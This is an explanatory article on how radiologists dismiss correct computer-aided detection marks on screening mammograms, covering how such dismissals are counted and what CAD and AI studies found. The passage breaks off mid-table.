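# Dismissal of correct computer-aided detection marks in mammography and clinical practice

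## How mammograms are read and where computer marks enter

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious places on a medical image for a human reader. Breast screening clinics have used it since 1998, mainly to catch cancers that a radiologist would otherwise overlook. Sometimes the software marks such a cancer, but the radiologist looks at the mark and decides it isn't a sign of cancer. A mark is correct if it lies on disease that pathology or follow-up later confirms. A dismissal is the decision to take no action on a mark.

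*Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 study, had seven radiologists judge old mammograms, first alone and then with the output of a prototype program named cmAssist. One mammogram came from a 63-year-old woman with a small cancer with a spiky outline in her left breast. Her breast tissue was fatty, which normally makes a tumour easier to see, yet more than three years passed before doctors diagnosed the cancer. cmAssist drew a box around it on one of the two views of that breast and gave it a score of 78. One radiologist had already decided to recall the woman for further tests, and four more decided to do so after seeing the box. The other two still judged the mammogram normal after seeing the correct mark.

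### The screening examination

A screening mammogram is a set of four breast X-rays taken of a woman without symptoms. A radiographer compresses each breast and takes one view from above (the craniocaudal view) and one at an angle from the side (the mediolateral oblique view). Overlapping glandular tissue can hide a tumour, so a cancer may show on one view and barely appear on the other. Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 for screening every two years, and the United Kingdom invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years.

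Few women who attend screening have cancer. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women through the German programme. Of every 1,000, about 42 went on to further tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had breast cancer. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined five British services, which recalled 4.0% of women and found about 8 cancers per 1,000. At these rates, a reader encounters three or four cancers in every 500 mammograms.

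Each examination ends with a decision on whether to recall the woman for further tests. These are ultrasound, more X-ray views or sometimes magnetic resonance imaging, followed by a biopsy if the finding still looks suspicious. A woman who is not recalled waits until the next screening round. If she has cancer, it is found either between screens (an interval cancer) or at the next screen (a next-round cancer).

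Interval and next-round cancers are common compared with those found at the screen itself. Among 115,973 women, Kelly and colleagues counted 876 screen-detected cancers, 336 interval cancers and 789 next-round cancers, all within 39 months. Not all of these later cancers were missed at the screen. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, a study from the Australian programme, notes that some cancers arise only after the screen and leave no sign on it.

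### One reader or two

In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, and CAD was meant to take the place of a second reader. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, cite a survey of 257 American radiologists, 72% of whom did no double reading of screening mammograms. They also cite estimates that a lone reader can miss 16% to 31% of detectable cancers.

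Double reading, in which two readers judge each mammogram, is standard in most European programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it finds more cancers than single reading but roughly doubles the work. Whether the second reader knows the first reader's judgement depends on the service.

Two readers sometimes disagree, so these programmes need arbitration, a further decision by a third reader or a panel. In Australia, a highly experienced third reader settles disagreements. In Germany, a consensus conference of at least the two readers and a head radiologist reviews every examination that either reader found suspicious. British practice varies. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two London centres under ordinary double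 reading. The centre that arbitrated only disagreements sent 3.9% of its examinations to a panel, and the one that arbitrated every recall sent 11.3%.

Panels dismiss most of the cases they review. In the German data of Eisemann and colleagues, the panel discussed 11.8% of all women and recalled 4.2%, so it released nearly two of every three of those it discussed. Panels routinely overruled suspicions before any of them came from software.

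### Four measures

The table shows invented results for 1,000 screened women.

| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| No cancer | 34 | 958 | 992 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall, here 958 of 992, or 96.6%. The recall rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 6 of 40, or 15%. PPV is low despite the high specificity because so few of the women have cancer that even a small false-alarm rate produces 34 false recalls, compared with 6 correct ones.

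The same measures apply to software, with marks or flags in place of recalls. The PPV of a mark is the probability that it lies on a cancer.

A study's reported sensitivity depends on which cancers it includes in the denominator. For ordinary double reading after arbitration, Warren and colleagues report a sensitivity of 92.6% when they count only the cancers found at that screen. For the same readers and mammograms, sensitivity drops to 48.0% when they also count the interval and next-round cancers of the following 39 months.

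### From image to mark

Google's software, which both British studies tested, analyzes the image files using three models. The first processes all four views together and estimates whether the examination contains a cancer. The second searches each view separately and draws boxes around possible lesions. The third combines their outputs to score each box, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole examination.

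Someone has to choose a threshold score, and the program displays only the boxes that score above it. These boxes are the marks. The program can also flag the whole examination as suspicious. It can correctly flag an examination but put the mark in the wrong place, which matters a good deal when counting dismissals. On the mammogram of the 63-year-old woman, cmAssist also scored what looked like two small round masses higher up in the breast, but it displayed no box because the score was below the threshold. A mammogram taken a year later showed that they had not changed.

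With a lower threshold, the software finds more cancers but also makes more false marks. Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and each examination from 1 to 10. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared version 2.1.0 in November 2024 and published a summary with the company's test results at several thresholds (FDA, 2024). On two-dimensional mammograms, sensitivity was 97.4% with the threshold set for 70% specificity and 80.8% with it set for 97%. Moving from the first setting to the second would cut false flags among the 992 healthy women in the table above from about 298 to about 30, but the software would miss roughly one cancer in five instead of one in forty.

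A threshold that suits one clinic or year may not suit another. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at two London services without letting it affect care, it flagged 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, respectively. The team had set the threshold using images from 2016, and the 2023 images were different enough that it no longer suited them. After about two weeks, the team chose a stricter threshold.

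### Where a reader meets the output

Some radiologists can view the marks while they read a mammogram. The FDA cleared Transpara for this use, and a radiologist may consult it before, during or after looking at the images. There may be no record of what the radiologist thought before seeing a mark, so it can be hard to tell whether they dismissed the mark or had already rejected the finding.

Other systems show their marks only after the reader has finished an unaided reading. Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009) explain in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* that the FDA required this order for early CAD. Radiologists then had to judge each mark, and they were not to drop a finding of their own because the software had left it unmarked. The German programme studied by Eisemann and colleagues used a narrower version called a safety net. An alert appears only if the reader has called the examination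 normal and the software has rated it highly suspicious, so every alert contradicts a judgement the reader has just made. The alert shows the suspicious region, and the reader must accept or reject the suggestion.

The third possibility is arbitration, where the software counts as a reader and people first see its output on the panel. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with Google's system and had pairs of readers arbitrate. The pairs looked at the current mammogram and any previous one, then at the software's boxes and the first reader's notes. The boxes had no scores, so a box that had barely passed the threshold looked the same as one far above it.

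In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added Transpara to the two human readers at a German screening unit. In the version they used, a region score of 60 or more gave the examination the top score of 10 and sent it to the consensus conference. One 69-year-old woman's examination was sent there because of a region score of 64, although neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. The software had classed the finding as a mass. The conference called it an architectural distortion (a pulling-together of the tissue) and followed it up, and pathology confirmed an invasive cancer. If the conference had dismissed the mark, this would have been a case of a correct mark being dismissed. In another trial that Lehnen and colleagues describe, a single radiologist instead reviewed the examinations that only the software had flagged.

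### From CAD to deep learning

Work on automatic detection in mammograms began in earnest in the mid-1980s, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. The FDA approved the first commercial system, the ImageChecker M1000 from the Californian company R2 Technology, on 26 June 1998. According to the approval statement in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the system is meant to reduce oversights by pointing to areas that may deserve a second review. Mammograms were still on film. *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, published that year in Oncology NEWS International, described how a laser scanned the film, the computer put markers on a video display, and the radiologist looked at those places again on the original film.

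*Expanding Horizons* (Retson and Eghtedari, 2023) describes a computer-aided detection (CAD) system that ran two detectors side by side. One looked for calcifications, the tiny calcium specks that can accompany early cancer, and required at least three bright spots above a set level. The other looked for masses, larger objects with lines radiating from a centre. The developers had trained the system on only several hundred mammograms, and it took about six minutes per examination. CAD systems of this kind often didn't show the radiologist how suspicious a marked place was.

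American insurers began to pay for CAD in 2002, and the share of digital screening mammograms read with it rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Masud and colleagues report that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid about $7 per image and private insurers paid more than $20. Insurers paid nothing extra for a second radiologist's reading. It is less clear how much CAD helped patients. The systems produced an average of one to two false marks per examination, and a large analysis of community practice, which Ciurescu and colleagues cite, found no gain in accuracy.

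Older CAD programs applied a statistical classifier to features that engineers had designed by hand, as *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* explains, so their ability to find calcifications depended on how well the engineers had described them. The systems that replaced CAD, which most authors now call AI, use deep-learning networks that work out their own features from examples, and they train on far more examples. Google trained its system on mammograms from 76,142 women, and ScreenPoint trained an earlier version of Transpara on more than 200,000 mammograms, over 10,000 of them with proven cancer.

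The clearest change for readers is the drop in false marks. Warren and colleagues measured 0.12 per examination with Google's system, compared with 1.59 in an earlier British study of CAD. Some current systems also show a score beside each mark, so that readers can tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. Systems differ in whether they use earlier images. Readers routinely check whether a spot has changed since the last screen, but the Google system in the British studies analysed only the current four views. Transpara 2.1.0 can adjust its findings based on earlier mammograms.

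## How a dismissed correct mark is identified and counted

Suppose a radiologist judges a woman's mammogram normal, and eight months later she has breast cancer. Someone rechecks the mammogram and finds a computer mark. It counts as a dismissed correct mark only if it lay on the cancer, the software displayed it when the radiologist read the images, the radiologist saw it, and neither the radiologist nor a panel acted on it.

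### From 18 missed cancers to three dismissals

Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, could check most of these conditions for 24,427 patients screened at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. A single radiologist read each mammogram with Transpara's marks available on screen. The radiologists did not recall 18 patients who were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Eight of these cancers were found as a lump, nine on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of high-risk women, and one by chance on a chest scan.

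Transpara rated eight of the 18 examinations low risk, and it displays no marks at that rating. It marked the other ten, but in seven of them the marks were in a different part of the breast from the cancer. In the remaining three, it displayed a correct mark, but the patient was not recalled.

The radiologists could see those three marks, but the study has no data on what each radiologist looked at or why they decided against recall, so any claim that they looked at the marks is an inference. The German safety net gives firmer evidence because the reader has to accept or reject every alert.

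Some suspicious regions also never get a mark on the screen, so readers have no mark to dismiss. The Johns Hopkins team excluded about a tenth of its mammograms because the AI output was missing. The software drew at most two marks per view, so a mark on a surgical scar or a metal clip from an old biopsy could take the place of one on a cancer.

The last condition, that no action followed, can be hard to check. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) studied 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. At the original screen, a consensus conference had discussed 31 of the women, and 16 had further tests, some including a biopsy, that found no cancer. If software had marked those 16 cancers, it would be unfair to count the marks as dismissed.

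Conversely, a reader may dismiss a correct mark but still recall the woman because of another spot. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, analysed quality tests taken by 1,258 British readers. The average reader recalled 87.5% of the breasts that contained cancer but correctly located and recalled 83.2% of the cancers. Some of the correct recalls were therefore based on the wrong spot, which a clinic's recall records would not show.

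### Right examination, wrong place

Some studies count correct flags, which apply to a whole examination, and others count correct marks, which apply to a lesion. At Johns Hopkins, Transpara flagged 188 of the 205 examinations with cancer (92%) and marked the cancer itself in 175 (85%). More than half of this gap comes from the 18 cancers that the radiologists missed, of which the software flagged ten and marked three. Of the 187 cancers they found, it flagged 178 and marked 172. Counting flags would therefore give ten dismissals, although at most three women had a correct mark for the radiologist to dismiss.

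Other studies found a similar gap. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system on old British mammograms, it flagged 25.0% of those that preceded an interval cancer. It pointed to the correct breast in 88.0% of the flagged cases and to the precise lesion in 58.1%. It therefore probably marked about one interval cancer in seven correctly, although the team had outlines of the lesions from only two of its five services.

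The gap is widest for cancers that don't show on the mammogram. In *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (Yu, Hoyt and colleagues, 2025), radiologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) reviewed 148 interval cancers and classed 24% as occult, meaning invisible on the mammogram even in retrospect. According to UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers* (2025), Transpara flagged 69% of the mammograms with occult cancers but marked the cancer only 22% of the time, so most of these flags were for something other than the cancer.

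A reader who checks a mark in the wrong place, finds nothing there and dismisses it has judged that spot correctly. The mark might still have helped the woman if it had led to a recall, since the follow-up tests could have found her cancer.

Many large studies can't show whether a mark was on the cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that 38% of interval cancers had an AI score in the top 10%, but it had no data on where the marks lay. The panels studied by Warren and colleagues overruled the software's recall of some women who later had cancer, and whether they dismissed correct marks also depends on where those marks lay.

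Even with locations, researchers need a rule for what counts as a hit. Taib and colleagues used an outline around each cancer, based on the biopsy site, and accepted any mark inside it that scored above the recall threshold. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, accepted only the region with the highest score. If the cancer had the second-highest score, they counted it as a miss. They acknowledge that this rule may be too strict.

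### One view or both

Software may mark a cancer on one of the two views of a breast and not on the other. The Norwegian studies count a match on either view as correct, which makes a large difference for interval cancers. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) looked at cancers with Transpara's top examination score of 10. Of 126 cancers found at screening, Transpara had marked 100 (79%) on both views. Of 120 interval cancers, it had marked 93 on at least one view but only 26 (22%) on both. If a correct mark required a match on both views, 67 of those 93 (72%) would no longer count as correctly marked.

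A mark on one view can still deserve action. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) note in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* that radiologists may recall a woman for a suspicious finding on a single view. The researchers expect the second view to matter more when the signs are very subtle. Koch and colleagues doubt that a subtle finding on one view would justify recall in ordinary screening, and most of the correctly marked interval cancers in their study were subtle findings on one view.

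### How long to keep watching

A mark on a spot that looks healthy becomes correct if a cancer later appears there, so the number of dismissals counted grows with the length of follow-up. The Johns Hopkins count stops after one year. Kelly and colleagues followed British women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screen. By their percentages, Google's system flagged about 84 of the 336 interval cancers and about 198 of the 789 next-round cancers. If readers had seen and dismissed all those flags, a study that stopped just before the next screen would have counted about 84 dismissals, while one that included it would have counted about 282.

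Some correct marks appear several years before diagnosis. Martiniussen and colleagues examined 61 women with screen-detected cancer whose two previous mammograms had both scored in the top 10% on at least one of two AI models. The commercial model, from the Korean company Lunit, had correctly marked 61% of its cases four years before diagnosis and 81% two years before. A Norwegian research model had marked 57% and 75%. With one year of follow-up, all of these marks would have counted as false. The women were not typical, because each model gave high scores to both earlier mammograms in only about one in six of the 281 women with cancer and two earlier screens that the team started with.

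Confirming that a mark is false also requires long follow-up. A companion study from the same group, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), counted a high score as a false alarm only if the woman had no cancer through two further screening rounds, or up to six years.

Longer follow-up picks up slow-growing cancers that a reader might have caught, but it also picks up cancers that were barely present, or absent, on the day of the screen.

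### Would the spot have justified recall?

Radiologists check the earlier screening mammogram at the site where the cancer later appeared and judge how visible it was, usually using the categories in European guidelines. The mammogram is a false negative if it shows an obvious finding. A minimal sign is "significant" if it is subtle and would not necessarily have warranted recall, and "non-specific" if recall would have been unlikely. The mammogram is a true negative if it shows nothing that warrants recall.

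The table combines these judgements with the location of the AI marks. Moshina and colleagues reviewed 46 interval cancers from a Norwegian trial of tomosynthesis, a type of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. Koch and colleagues reviewed the 120 interval cancers with a top score on ordinary mammograms.

| Radiologists' judgement | Moshina: cancers | Moshina: correctly marked | Koch: cancers | Koch: correctly marked |
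|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | 8 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| Minimal sign, significant | 10 | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| Minimal sign, non-specific | 9 | 5 | 38 | 31 |
| True negative | 19 | 1 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 46 | 16 | 120 | 93 |

In Moshina's study, the software correctly marked 35% of the cancers. Only 22% of all the cancers were both correctly marked and in one of the two most visible categories, and 11% were correctly marked and obvious. In Koch's study, 68 of the 93 correct marks were on spots that the radiologists considered non-specific or normal, even though they knew a cancer had appeared there.

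Which signs reviewers count as visible can affect the result as much as how well the software performs. Koch's 25 correct marks in the two most visible categories represent about 8% of all 305 interval cancers in the original data. An earlier Swedish study by Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, reports 19% (83 of 429), but the Swedish team counted every minimal sign as visible. Including non-specific signs raises Koch's Norwegian figure to about 18%.

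The UCLA reviewers addressed recall more directly by dividing minimal signs into actionable and non-actionable ones. Transpara flagged 89% of the mammograms with actionable signs and 72% of those with non-actionable signs. Many of these flags would have given a reader good reason to act, but others would have drawn attention to signs too faint to justify recall.

The case for recall is weaker on earlier mammograms. In the study by Martiniussen and colleagues, radiologists reviewed mammograms taken four years before diagnosis and classed 89% of each AI model's correctly marked spots as true negative or non-specific. At diagnosis, 17 of the 61 cancers appeared as a mass with a spiky outline, a classic sign of breast cancer, but none had looked like that two or four years earlier.

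These reviews probably overstate how much a reader could have seen at the original reading. Lång and colleagues note that reviewers who know about the cancer classify more cases as missed than reviewers who don't. Teams guard against this to different degrees. Koch's reviewers could see both the later diagnostic images and the AI marks. Moshina's reviewers knew where the cancer was but not where the software had put its marks. Subelack and colleagues hid the location of the cancers and mixed in 90 normal mammograms. Their reviewers still judged that 37 of the 119 interval cancers (31%) had warranted further tests.

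Dismissing a correct mark can be a reasonable decision. Counting dismissals is separate from judging whether they were mistakes, and that judgment depends heavily on who does the review and what they know.

### Three rates from the same 1,000 cancers

In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 screened women have cancer. A reader judges each mammogram without the software, then sees its marks and may change the decision. For simplicity, the reader never drops their own findings, and recalls a woman whose cancer they first missed only if the software marked it correctly.

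| | Correctly marked | Not correctly marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the reader alone | 680 | 70 | 750 |
| Missed at first, recalled after the mark | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Missed both times | 80 | 130 | 210 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The reader dismissed 80 correct marks. There are three common ways to turn that number into a rate:

- **Share of all correct marks:** 80 of 800, or 10%. Most correct marks lie on cancers that the reader has already found, so there is little chance of dismissing them.
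- **Share of correct marks on cancers the reader had missed unaided:** 80 of 120, or 67%. This covers only the marks that could have changed the reader's decision.
- **Share of finally missed cancers that had a correct mark:** 80 of 210, or 38%. This shows how many of the remaining misses the software had pointed out.

All three describe the same reader, who ignores two out of three marks that could have helped. The 71% often quoted for early CAD is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

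The first rate depends on how good the reader is without help. If a more skilled reader missed only 125 cancers, the software marked 60 of them, and the reader dismissed 40 of those marks, the first rate would fall to 5% (40 of 800 correct marks), but the second would still be 67% (40 of 60). The third rate depends on the software. If better software marked 200 of the original 250 missed cancers and the reader again dismissed two-thirds of those marks, about 73% of the remaining misses would have a correct mark. The third rate would rise even though the reader found more cancers.

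The Johns Hopkins data provide two of the three rates. The radiologists dismissed 3 of 175 correct marks (1.7%), and 3 of the 18 missed cancers had a correct mark (17%). Because so few cancers were missed, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 6% to 39%. The second rate, the share of potentially helpful marks that were dismissed, is unknown because the radiologists had the marks available during the reading and nobody recorded what they would have decided without them. This rate is 100% if they would have found all the other 172 marked cancers anyway, and much lower if the marks led them to many of those cancers.

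### What AI on old mammograms can show

Most figures on AI and interval cancers come from a different kind of study, in which researchers collect the mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with cancer and run the software on them for the first time. Bahl, Langarica and colleagues (2025), in *AI to Reduce the Interval Cancer Rate of Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, did this with 224 interval cancers at an American hospital. Lunit's software correctly marked 73 of them (32.6%), where a mark counted as correct only if it was at the site of the cancer.

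*AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes one patient, a 41-year-old woman who found a lump in her left breast ten months after a normal screening result. When researchers later ran the software on her screening images, it marked the site of the cancer on both views, with scores of 81 and 75 out of 100. No radiologist had dismissed that mark, because it did not exist when she was screened. A radiologist who saw it might have recalled her or decided that the marked area was normal tissue.

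In the invented example, a study of this kind would start with the 250 cancers that the reader missed without the software and find correct marks on 120, or 48%. That figure would be the same whether readers later acted on all 120 marks or none. Once the software is in use, each correct mark that a reader acts on removes a cancer from the missed group. If readers acted on 40 of the marks, a later study of the 210 cancers still missed would find correct marks on 80, or 38%, and those 80 would be dismissals.

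Researchers sometimes treat the first kind of figure as the number of interval cancers that AI could prevent. Koch and colleagues calculated that recalling every woman with a top score and a correct mark could in theory cut interval cancers by about 30%, but they thought much of that reduction was unlikely with radiologists making the decision. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may not recall a woman whose cancer was correctly marked, and that further tests may not find the cancer even if she is recalled.

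Ambinder and colleagues make a similar objection using their own results. Transpara had correctly marked three of their interval cancers in time, but the marks made no difference. All three had an intermediate score, which the software also gave to about 35% of examinations without cancer. But the difference between their 17% and the 33% in the study by Bahl and colleagues doesn't measure how many cancers the marks helped to find, because the two hospitals used different software and half of the missed cancers at Johns Hopkins were found on MRI, which can detect cancers that a mammogram does not show.

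## What studies of first-generation CAD found

### Eight radiologists in Chicago

The 71% comes from a laboratory experiment at the University of Chicago. For *Clinically missed cancer* (2012), Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues collected 300 film mammograms that radiologists had read as normal in ordinary practice. The radiologists had missed a cancer in 66 of these cases. The other 234 women stayed free of cancer for at least two more years.

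Eight radiologists read the whole set, usually with an earlier mammogram for comparison. They noted the location of every suspicious finding, graded it on BI-RADS (the standard American scale for mammogram findings) and recorded how confident they were about recalling the woman. Then they looked at the marks from a CAD system that was state of the art in 2003 and graded the mammograms again.

After the radiologists saw the marks, sensitivity rose by 9.9% and recalls by 12.1% in relative terms. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, a news report on an early presentation of the results in 2006, gives the underlying figures. Sensitivity rose from 58% to 64%, and recalls among the 234 healthy women rose from 76 to 85. A combined measure of accuracy, which also accounts for whether the reader located the cancer, rose from 0.641 to 0.659, just short of statistical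 significance. The radiologists ignored 71% of the correct marks on average.

Expectations had been much higher. Nover and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have reduced those misses by 77%. An estimate like this presumably counts every correct mark on a missed cancer as a cancer found. In Chicago, the share of cancers missed fell from 42% to 36%, a reduction of about one-seventh.

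### Which marks the 71% counts

According to the corrected conclusion of Nishikawa's abstract, radiologists failed to recognize a correct mark in 71% of "missed cancer cases". The 71% could be a share of the correct marks on all the cancers, or only of those on cancers that the reader in the study had missed before seeing the marks. The phrase "missed cancer cases" doesn't quite settle which, because a radiologist in the clinic had already missed every cancer in the set.

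The sensitivity figures suggest that the 71% dismissal rate covers only marks on cancers the radiologists had not already found. If it covered marks on all cancers, the radiologists would have recalled only 29% of the marked cancers. To reach an overall sensitivity of 64%, they would then have had to recall practically every unmarked cancer, and CAD could have marked no more than about half of the total. It seems unlikely that eight radiologists would find nearly all the unmarked cancers, each of which someone in the clinic had already missed, yet reject most of the marked ones.

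The other interpretation, that the 71% is a share of the correct marks on cancers the radiologist had missed unaided, is almost certainly right because it gives reasonable numbers. Without CAD, the average radiologist missed 42% of the 66 cancers, or about 28. With CAD, the same radiologist recalled about four more. If those four were the 29% of helpful marks that radiologists acted on, CAD had correctly marked about 14 of the 28 missed cancers, and the radiologist dismissed ten of the marks. This is an inference from rounded averages, but the first interpretation would require a very unusual group of radiologists.

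People easily misread the 71% figure, which applies only to a group of marks that all lay on cancers. A summary of Nishikawa and colleagues on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, describes radiologists as ignoring more than two-thirds of the system's prompts. That would include the false marks, a much larger group of about 600, or two per mammogram, most of which the radiologists rightly ignored.

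### Marks on a single view

When a cancer was visible on both views of the breast, the Chicago radiologists were twice as likely to dismiss a correct CAD mark if the software had marked the cancer on only one view instead of both. Diagnostic Imaging gives two possible reasons. Cancers marked on only one view are often very subtle, so radiologists may consider them too insignificant to pursue. Cancers marked on both views tend to be more conspicuous, so radiologists recognize them more readily once the software points them out.

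It is unclear how much the missing second mark itself matters, because the Chicago team compared different cancers. Radiologists might dismiss a mark on only one view because they expect the software to find a real cancer on both. Or they might reject the same faint shadow however many marks it had. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding or removing the second mark on the same mammograms.

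If radiologists do distrust a mark because CAD left the other view unmarked, they will dismiss many correct marks on masses. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist at the Elizabeth Wende Breast Clinic in Rochester, New York, presented results at the same 2006 meeting from 202 lesions confirmed by biopsy. CAD marked 65% of the masses on only one view, while it marked 75% of the calcifications on both. It also detected far fewer masses (61%) than calcifications (90%). Destounis recommended checking earlier mammograms or taking an extra view before dismissing a mark that appears on only one view. Nishikawa wanted better software that would match findings across the two views.

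### Experiments in Florence and Britain

An older Italian experiment makes it less likely that the Chicago result was peculiar to one system or one group of readers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003), 19 radiologists from Tuscany's screening programme read 120 mammograms that had all been passed as normal. Of the women screened, 31 had developed an interval cancer within two years. On review, 11 of their mammograms were false negatives and 20 showed only minimal signs. The radiologists read the full set again one or two weeks after the first reading, this time with the CAD marks printed on paper.

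CAD marked 10 of the 11 false-negative cancers but only 5 of the 20 with minimal signs. On the 11, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 50.2% to 62.6%. Although the paper gives no dismissal rate, its figures are enough to estimate one:

- The 19 radiologists made 209 readings of these 11 cancers. They missed the cancer in about 104 of the readings without CAD.
- With CAD, they recalled about 26 of those 104.
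- CAD had left one of the 11 cancers unmarked. If all 19 radiologists had missed that one, 85 of the misses had a correct mark. If none had, all 104 did.
- The radiologists therefore dismissed between 59 of 85 marks (69%) and 78 of 104 (75%).

This is close to the Chicago figure, even though the software, the radiologists and the country were all different. The true rate in Florence may be somewhat higher. Ciatto and colleagues credited CAD with every marked cancer that a radiologist missed the first time and recalled the second, but people who read the same mammogram twice sometimes change their minds without help. The Florence radiologists also had little practice, having received only a short demonstration of how to use the printouts before the second reading.

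CAD made an average of 2.8 marks per mammogram and marked the mammograms of 82% of the healthy women. The marks that the radiologists did act on raised the share of healthy women they recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%.

British researchers ran larger experiments and found less benefit. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, recruited 50 readers from five screening centres: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians. Each read 180 mammograms twice, once with a sheet of marks from R2's ImageChecker and once without, with the sessions in random order. Sixty of the mammograms showed cancers, 40 from routine screening and 20 interval cancers that earlier readers had missed. Neither sensitivity nor specificity changed significantly.

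The team then built a second set to favour CAD. Earlier readers had missed all 44 of its cancers, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that CAD had marked. With CAD, the sensitivity of 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%, which was still not quite statistically significant. Taylor and colleagues suggest that CAD made too many false marks, did poorly on subtle cancers and gave no help in deciding whether a marked spot was malignant.

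*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) concludes that readers do not ignore marks. It re-examined the paper forms from the first experiment, on which the British readers had drawn the position of each finding. The analysis concentrated on 45 women whose cancers at least one reader had failed to recall, and compared how readers treated each cancerous area with and without CAD. Where CAD had marked the area correctly, readers were about 2 percentage points more likely to call it suspicious. False marks had a larger effect, raising the chance that readers called a healthy area suspicious by about 5 points.

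Their result shows that readers did not ignore all correct marks, but it is compatible with a high dismissal rate. Without CAD, the readers failed to recall these 45 women for the right area in about 42% of readings, and a gain of 2 points on marked areas leaves nearly all of those failures in place. Less accurate readers benefited most, mainly on moderately difficult cancers, while the best 10% to 20% of readers may have done slightly worse on some cancers when they saw a correct mark.

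In about 13.5% of the recalls of these 45 women in Alberdi's reanalysis, readers recalled the woman for the wrong spot and did not identify the cancer as suspicious. This happened 196 times with CAD and 196 times without it.

### CAD in the clinic

In all four experiments, about a fifth to a third of the mammograms showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at a screening clinic. The readers also knew that their decisions would not lead to needless biopsies. Both conditions should make readers more willing to act on a mark, so dismissals might be more common in practice.

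The best-known clinical study, by Freer and Ulissey, followed nearly 13,000 women at an American community breast centre. Nover and colleagues report that the radiologists rejected 97.4% of all CAD marks, and that acting on the rest increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, from 41 to 49, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

This 97.4% covers every mark on every woman, and nearly all of those women were healthy, so it has almost nothing to do with the dismissal of correct marks. The 49 cancers don't measure such dismissals either, because they are the ones that the radiologists found after looking at the marks. A cancer whose mark they had rejected would not be among them. To count dismissed correct marks, the researchers would have had to wait and see which of the other women later developed cancer.

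AuntMinnie's *Ignoring breast CAD detections cuts sensitivity*, a 2009 article on a radiology news site, describes Destounis's audit of 60 cancers that radiologists at her Rochester clinic had missed between 2004 and 2008. All 60 were visible in retrospect on an earlier mammogram. CAD had marked 24 of them (40%) on the most recent earlier mammogram, but nobody had acted on the marks. The share would probably be higher with complete records, because 13 of the women had no earlier digital file with CAD. A second radiologist read every examination at this clinic, usually knowing what the first had decided, so two radiologists had passed over each of the 24 marks.

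Destounis drew on her own experience to suggest why radiologists dismiss correct marks. They may be focused on a cyst in the other breast or on calcium that turns out to be benign, or the marked area may not look worrying enough. She also thought that expert readers have usually made up their minds before they turn CAD on, whereas novices "believe the marks and run with them". These are one clinician's impressions, but few of the large studies asked readers for their reasons.

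An audit that begins with missed cancers leaves out the correct marks that radiologists accepted. Two British projects counted both.

In the first, Gilbert, McGee and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour*, took 10,267 screening mammograms from 1996, which two readers had judged at the time, and had a single new reader judge each one with CAD. The new decisions had no effect on the women. But because years had passed, the researchers knew which cancers the original readers had found and which had come to light later. The new readers did very differently on the two groups:

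| When the cancer came to light | Correct marks dismissed |
|---|---|
| At the 1996 screen | 7 of 83 (8%) |
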